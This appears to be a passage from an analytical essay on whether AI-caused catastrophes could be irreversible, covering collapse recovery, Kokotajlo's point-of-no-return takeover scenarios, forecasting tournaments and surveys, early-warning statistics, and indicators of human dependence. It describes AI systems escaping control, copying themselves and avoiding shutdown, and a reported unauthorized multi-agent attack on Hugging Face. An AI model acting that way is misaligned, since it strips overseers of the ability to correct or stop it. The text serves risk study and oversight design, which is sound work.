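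This affects how to interpret Rodriguez's probabilities, which are for the return of industry. Suppose the chance of that is 97 percent, but one in five recovered worlds (an invented figure) ends up under a permanent tyranny. The chance of a recovery worth having is then about 78 percent, and the risk of tyranny lowers it more than the 3 percent chance that industry never returns.

### What changes when AI is the cause

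AI has never caused a civilization to collapse, so any answer is conjecture based on evidence from other disasters. Some collapses caused by AI would closely resemble those disasters. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, for example, the survivors would face the aftermath of a pandemic, and how the pathogen was designed would have little effect on their recovery. Rodriguez's analysis would then apply almost unchanged.

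It applies much less well if hostile or uncontrolled AI systems are still running. Droughts and local epidemics strike some groups of survivors and miss others, but a system that could find people anywhere would threaten them all at once. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a system exists and would destroy every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent, however many groups there are, and the 1 in 3,000 figure no longer applies.

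Time would also matter more. If leftover AI systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out the survivors, and rebuilding took 1,000 years on average, the chance of recovery would be about 50 percent instead of 99.9 percent. But if those systems broke down after 50 years, survivors would have a 95 percent chance of outlasting them.

The AI systems would probably break down too if they depended on human industry. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and a collapse would cut off all three. An AI system could keep running only if it controlled its own power plants and factories, in which case industry would not have collapsed. People would live beside a working industrial economy that they couldn't use. That is closer to permanent disempowerment than to unrecoverable collapse, and the history of Rome or the Maya offers little evidence about it.

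A second worry is that society may come to depend on AI that nobody can repair. Manheim argues in general terms that a certain kind of complexity creates fragility, which can pose a catastrophic or even existential risk. If AI systems ran power grids, water supplies and food distribution, their failure could cause a collapse without hostile intent. Subsistence farmers would probably be least affected. The lasting damage would come from the loss of skills that people had stopped practising long before the failure. After fifty years in which machines did most of the engineering, there might be no engineers left to explain the manuals to survivors.

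Case D could do even more harm. If courts, public administration and the habits that support them had decayed before the collapse, the survivors would start without the institutions that make up the largest part of Rodriguez's estimate. This is one way a reversible decline could make an otherwise recoverable collapse permanent.

AI systems that survived the collapse might instead speed up rebuilding. A working model on a single computer with solar panels could answer questions that books don't cover, and might replace some of the lost teachers. It would help only while the hardware lasted, since the precision industry that makes computer chips would be among the last to return. If natural disasters are the only remaining threat, cutting the wait from 1,000 years to 100 raises the chance of recovery only from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, although it would spare many generations from poverty. With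 the 1 in 1,000 yearly threat from leftover systems, the same speed-up raises the chance of recovery from about 50 to about 91 percent.

Survivors might also refuse to rebuild because they blamed technology for the collapse. Rodriguez considers this for technological disasters in general and finds it implausible, because every group would have to refuse for thousands of years, despite the obvious benefits to any group that changed its mind, and enforcing a worldwide ban would require advanced weapons and surveillance. Her argument is convincing for ordinary disasters but weaker for AI, because a surviving AI system might be the means of enforcement that she assumes the survivors would lack.

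Recovery seems likely, though far from certain, if AI causes the collapse and then stops working. If AI systems keep running and people can't control them, past collapses are no use for estimating the chance of recovery.

| What to find out | Would favour recovery | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can people run essential services without AI? | Engineers regularly restart a power grid with its AI systems switched off | Trials fail even with experienced staff |
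| Can people learn industry from books? | Untrained volunteers make generators and fertilizer from printed instructions | They fail at steps that only a practised worker can demonstrate |
| Is an industrial revolution a rare accident? | Rome or Song China lacked only luck | Britain had a necessary condition that almost never occurs |
| Will fuel and farmland remain? | Plenty of coal stays near the surface, and warming is moderate | Easy coal runs out, or heat rules out farming in most regions |
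| Can AI outlast human industry? | AI systems stop soon after supply chains do | AI systems run their own mines, power plants and chip factories |

The tests in the first two rows would be fairly cheap. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same using his instructions. Nobody has shown that a group could go from such a workshop to a working power grid.

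## Whether an irreversible change can be recognized in time

Nobody can confirm that a change is permanent until humanity's future is over. Suppose one dictatorship has a 0.1 percent chance of falling each year and another has no chance of falling. The first still has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, so surviving that long barely helps distinguish the two. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years, however, is only about 1 in 22,000. It is easier to be sure that extinction is permanent, but nobody would be alive to confirm it.

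Every measure of permanence is a proxy. Researchers have asked experts for forecasts, looked for statistical signs that a society is losing resilience, and tried to measure how much influence people keep when they use AI. A proxy helps only if it changes while people can still act, which may be long before anyone sees serious harm.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer realistically prevent a bad outcome. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people working to reduce AI risk should plan around this date and not around the day when AI systems visibly take political control. He gives three examples of how the chance to act could disappear first:

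- A laboratory still has a superhuman AI system safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon release their own versions, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The conquest of the world might take years, but nobody can stop it.
- Many weaker AI systems are spreading through the economy. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
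- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

In the last two examples, an observer would see a booming economy or an unusually bitter political quarrel, and the harm would come later. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a single action by an AI system could start a process that continues without further AI involvement.

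Suppose a country automates its courts and closes its law schools. New judges need ten years of training from experienced ones, and the last experienced judge will retire in 2050, so students must start by 2040. If the automated courts begin to rule badly in 2045, the country will have missed that deadline by five years, even though the courts were still working well when it passed. The country could still recover if others lent it teachers, so the deadline for recovery depends on what help is available as well as on what has gone wrong.

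Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. One critic replied that the loss is really gradual and any single date only approximates it. This seems right, because if the chance of preventing a disaster falls from 80 percent to 60, 40, 20 and 5 percent over successive years, no fact determines which year was the point of no return. The idea of a point of no return is still useful because it directs attention to the falling chance of prevention rather than to the disaster itself.

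Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss might at first be hard to distinguish from a serious but temporary failure.

### What forecasters predict

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

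The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and it counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12 percent and 3 percent. Neither threshold measures irreversibility directly, because humanity might eventually recover from a population of 5,000 or fail to recover from one of 4 billion.

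The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure irreversibility more directly in a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which it ran in spring 2023 and published in 2024. It recruited 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, according to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by members of the effective altruism community, so neither group was a random sample.

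An existential catastrophe in this study meant extinction or unrecoverable collapse. A collapse was unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years without interruption, either

- the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or
- fewer than a million people were alive.

The economic threshold is about 1 percent of world output in 2022, which was roughly $100 trillion. A world of 800 million farmers who each produced $1,000 a year would fall below it. The numbers make the question precise, but nobody could know the answer until a million years after the collapse began.

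The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in AI, defines the outcome in words instead of numbers. It asks how likely progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question, giving a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

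AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median doubled to 10 percent while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5 to 10. The change in the mean may therefore be the better guide to how much opinion moved. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

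AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take its survey, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

### How the definition changes the probability

The medians from these studies differ by a factor of several hundred.

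| Study | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Median estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament, 2022 | More than 10 percent of people die within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, AI experts 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Skeptics and concerned, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | Skeptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
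| Skeptics and concerned, 2023 | Extinction, a halving of the population, or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | Skeptics 30%, concerned 40% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | No limit | 10% |

Participants in the tournament gave a catastrophe four to six times the probability they gave extinction. In the 2023 study, the skeptics' estimate rose much more, from 0.12 percent to 30 percent, when the question covered more outcomes over a longer period, while the concerned group's estimate only doubled. Because the definition and the period changed together, we can't tell how much of the skeptics' increase came from the wider definition and how much from the extra nine centuries. The wider question also no longer required the harm to be irreversible, since a population that halves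 can grow back.

The numerical definition of collapse leaves out most of what some people fear. One commenter on the study thought it covered only about a quarter of the expected existential catastrophe from an AI takeover, because a takeover need not shrink the economy. An AI-run world could produce $1,000 trillion a year while humans controlled none of it. A forecaster who gives such an outcome a 15 percent chance, and an unrecoverable collapse or extinction a 5 percent chance, would correctly answer the institute's question with 5 percent.

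AI Impacts' wording includes that outcome but leaves each respondent to decide what "severe disempowerment" means. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who answers 10 percent might put extinction at 9 percent and disempowerment at 1 percent, or the reverse. When AI Impacts asked a different group of researchers in 2023 about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent instead of 5. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The answers are therefore rough impressions that the question can influence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes a related objection, that asking about extinction encourages people to take it seriously.

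Definitions of catastrophe that don't require permanence give higher probabilities over much shorter periods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. They judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause such an outcome within five years if nobody changed course. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, so the chance implied by the ratings could be much lower.

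Case A counts as a catastrophe for these 272 experts but not for the tournament, because 10 million deaths are only about 0.1 percent of humanity. Case B easily passes the tournament's 10 percent threshold, but it ends 999,500 years too early to count as an unrecoverable collapse. No question the Forecasting Research Institute asked covers case C, in which people are comfortable but powerless. AI Impacts' survey does cover it if the respondent thinks comfortable people can be severely disempowered. Case D qualifies only as damage to democracy.

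The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the choice of definition. At a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was 50.5 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews in which one researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at about half. The interviews' producers acknowledge that their sample isn't representative.

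Agreement among estimates can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. The middle 90 percent of their estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which may include the published surveys. If so, their agreement adds almost no evidence.

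### Would the forecasters know by 2030?

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the skeptics and the concerned group what evidence could change their minds soon. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

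Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The change is small because even bad news would leave a skeptic thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a fairly informative question with a 20 percent chance of being answered yes. If a skeptic initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, a yes would raise that estimate to 3.4 percent and a no would lower it to 0.4 percent.

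The skeptics cared more about real demonstrations than theoretical arguments. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents according to SMARTmania, was an alarming demonstration that AI systems can coordinate to do something nobody authorized. It doesn't obviously answer the question about copying and shutdown, and it can't show whether a larger failure would be reversible.

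Evidence may not produce agreement in time, because people who disagree widely about the risk from AI by 2100 may still disagree when the point of no return arrives. They could still agree on precautions. One skeptic thought that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies, because both are far too high.

### Warning signs near a threshold

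Forecasts depend on opinion, but ordinary data may also show that a society is losing resilience. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews evidence that many complex systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a critical threshold, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the threshold model of accumulated harm, for instance, a small disturbance fades about thirteen times more slowly just before the collapse than at the start.

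Researchers rarely see a single shock and its recovery in isolation, so they look for indirect signs. Let y be how far a society is from its normal condition in a given year, measured perhaps by grain prices or new building. A simple model is

y next year = a × y this year + a new random shock

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a year. It is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one year's value and the next. If the shocks have variance s², y has variance s²/(1 − a²). A slower recovery therefore raises both the autocorrelation and the variance, even if the shocks get no larger.

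| Share of a disturbance left after a year (a) | Time for half of it to fade | Variance of y, if s² = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 10.3 |

A few researchers have looked for these signs in past societies. Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) used radiocarbon dates to estimate population in nine regions of Neolithic Europe where it grew after farming arrived and then collapsed. In seven of the nine, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Scheffer and colleagues (2021) used tree rings to date building activity among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, and found signs of slowing before several major transformations of those societies.

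These results suggest that some societies became fragile before they broke down, as the accumulative hypothesis would predict. But people survived the changes that followed. Populations grew again in Neolithic Europe, and Pueblo societies reorganized and continue today. Slower recovery can show that a society is close to a threshold, but not whether the society could return after crossing it.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, identified a serious problem with looking for warning signals only in systems known to have collapsed. They simulated systems whose underlying conditions never deteriorated but which sometimes crossed a threshold by chance. When they selected only the runs that ended in a transition, the usual tests produced too many false alarms, because just before a system drifts across a threshold by chance, it looks like one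 that is recovering slowly from disturbances. A historian who studies only societies that collapsed makes the same selection. Finding warning signals in seven of nine collapsed regions would be stronger evidence if similar regions that didn't collapse rarely showed them.

False alarms also matter when a test is applied to unselected cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 societies are close to a threshold, and a test detects 80 percent of those but gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the rest. It will raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so a society that receives a warning has about a 7 percent chance of being close to a threshold. That might justify a closer look, but not a drastic change of policy.

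Under the simple model, researchers would also need roughly fifty years of annual data before a change and another fifty after it to detect an increase in *a* from 0.5 to 0.8 with reasonable confidence. AI could transform an economy in less time than that. Monthly data would help less than one might expect, because the estimate's precision depends mainly on how many recoveries researchers have had time to observe. They might do better with systems that recover quickly, such as power grids and financial markets, where a few months of data contain many small shocks.

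### Shocks that give no warning

None of this helps with an abrupt shock from outside. A healthy society can recover quickly from every small disturbance until someone releases an engineered virus. The earlier data would correctly show that the society was far from a threshold, but the virus could still push it across. Case A involves such a shock, as do most decisive scenarios in which an AI system suddenly takes over. For these dangers, people need to monitor the source of the shock, for instance by testing what AI systems can do or tracking who has access to laboratories.

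Warning signs can also fail when conditions deteriorate too quickly. If a society takes three years to recover halfway from a disturbance, and AI pushes it from safety to the threshold in two years, it will reach the threshold before its data reflect how fragile it has become.

Lock-in creates the opposite problem. As a regime tightens its control, it may recover from protests faster each year, and its election results may vary less. Someone who looked only for slow recovery and high variance would conclude that the society was becoming safer. The risk of collapse would indeed be falling, but the same resilience would make it harder for people to change their rulers, so a stability index could improve steadily as the society approached case C.

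### Measuring human influence

To detect a change like case C, people need to measure influence directly. The largest attempt so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead users to distorted beliefs about reality, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. In some, for example, Claude wrote an entire personal message and the user seemed to send it word for word.

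Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential for disempowerment, though the rate was much higher for subjects such as relationships. Conversations with potential for disempowerment became more common over the study period, and users rated them higher than other conversations. This could make the problem harder to detect early, because people who enjoy losing influence are unlikely to complain about it. A company that trains its models to please users might also make the problem worse.

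The study measures potential harm within conversations, so it can't establish whether the harm is reversible. Someone who lets a chatbot write an apology today can write one without help tomorrow. To measure reversibility, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, ask some of them to give up the chatbot for a month, and see whether their judgement recovered. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about institutions, because people who think independently could still live under a government that no longer needed them.

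The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict when AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with an advantage over people at least as large as the one people had over other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. A commenter asked whether this would include people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. It probably would, although those people might still be able to dismiss the advisers. The question measures how much power AI has rather than whether people could take it back.

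In agencies and companies where people supervise AI systems, one common statistic is how often officials overrule the system. If officials in a benefits office overrule 1 decision in 1,000, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. Inspectors could find out by secretly inserting errors, much as airports test their staff by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If officials catch 160 of 200 planted errors one year and only 60 of 200 three years later, they are losing the ability to supervise, even if they overrule the system as often as before. The test doesn't measure whether officials can act on the errors they notice, so inspectors would also need to check what happens after an official objects.

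### What a usable indicator would need

A usable indicator has to measure whether a change can still be reversed, as well as the damage so far, which is all that legal thresholds for deaths and property damage measure. For an essential service, a natural indicator compares how long people would need to restore the service without AI with how long they could manage without the service. If engineers would need three weeks to get a city's water supply running by hand and the city has two days of stored water, the city already depends on the AI system. People can make this comparison without knowing where a hidden threshold lies. It works less well for political power, because nobody can safely test whether a government could be overthrown. The closest equivalent is an election in which those in power lose and accept the result.

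The indicator also has to give enough warning. Suppose inspectors score a government's ability to work without AI at 100 today, the score falls by 4 points a year, and repair becomes unrealistic at 40, which the government will reach in 15 years. If training replacement staff takes eight years, it has to begin by year 7, when the score is still 72. If scores are published two years late, the latest one available will then be 80, which few people would consider an emergency. A two-year delay is plausible, since AI Impacts took about 21 months to publish its latest survey.

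Its designers would need to know how often it gives false alarms. They could test it on agencies that automated heavily and later went back to human staff, as well as on those that couldn't. Leaving out the successful reversals would repeat the mistake that Boettiger and Hastings described.

Finally, outsiders must be able to check whether a change has become irreversible. In Greaves's Secret lock-in, only the inner circle knows that the regime has become permanent, and it has good reason to publish reassuring figures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a precedent from arms control in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and either side's experts could verify the result. Fujimoto and Benz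 think there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they appear, partly because methods for examining the inside of a model aren't yet reliable enough to convince everyone.

Some tests of dependence could come closer to that standard, because they don't require anyone to understand the model. Foreign observers could watch a power company run its grid for a day with the AI systems disconnected. They would need to choose the date themselves and give little notice, because they could not see whether the company had prepared specially for the test. If a government refused such inspections, its citizens would have a reason to insist on them while they still could, even though the refusal would not prove that the government had lost control.
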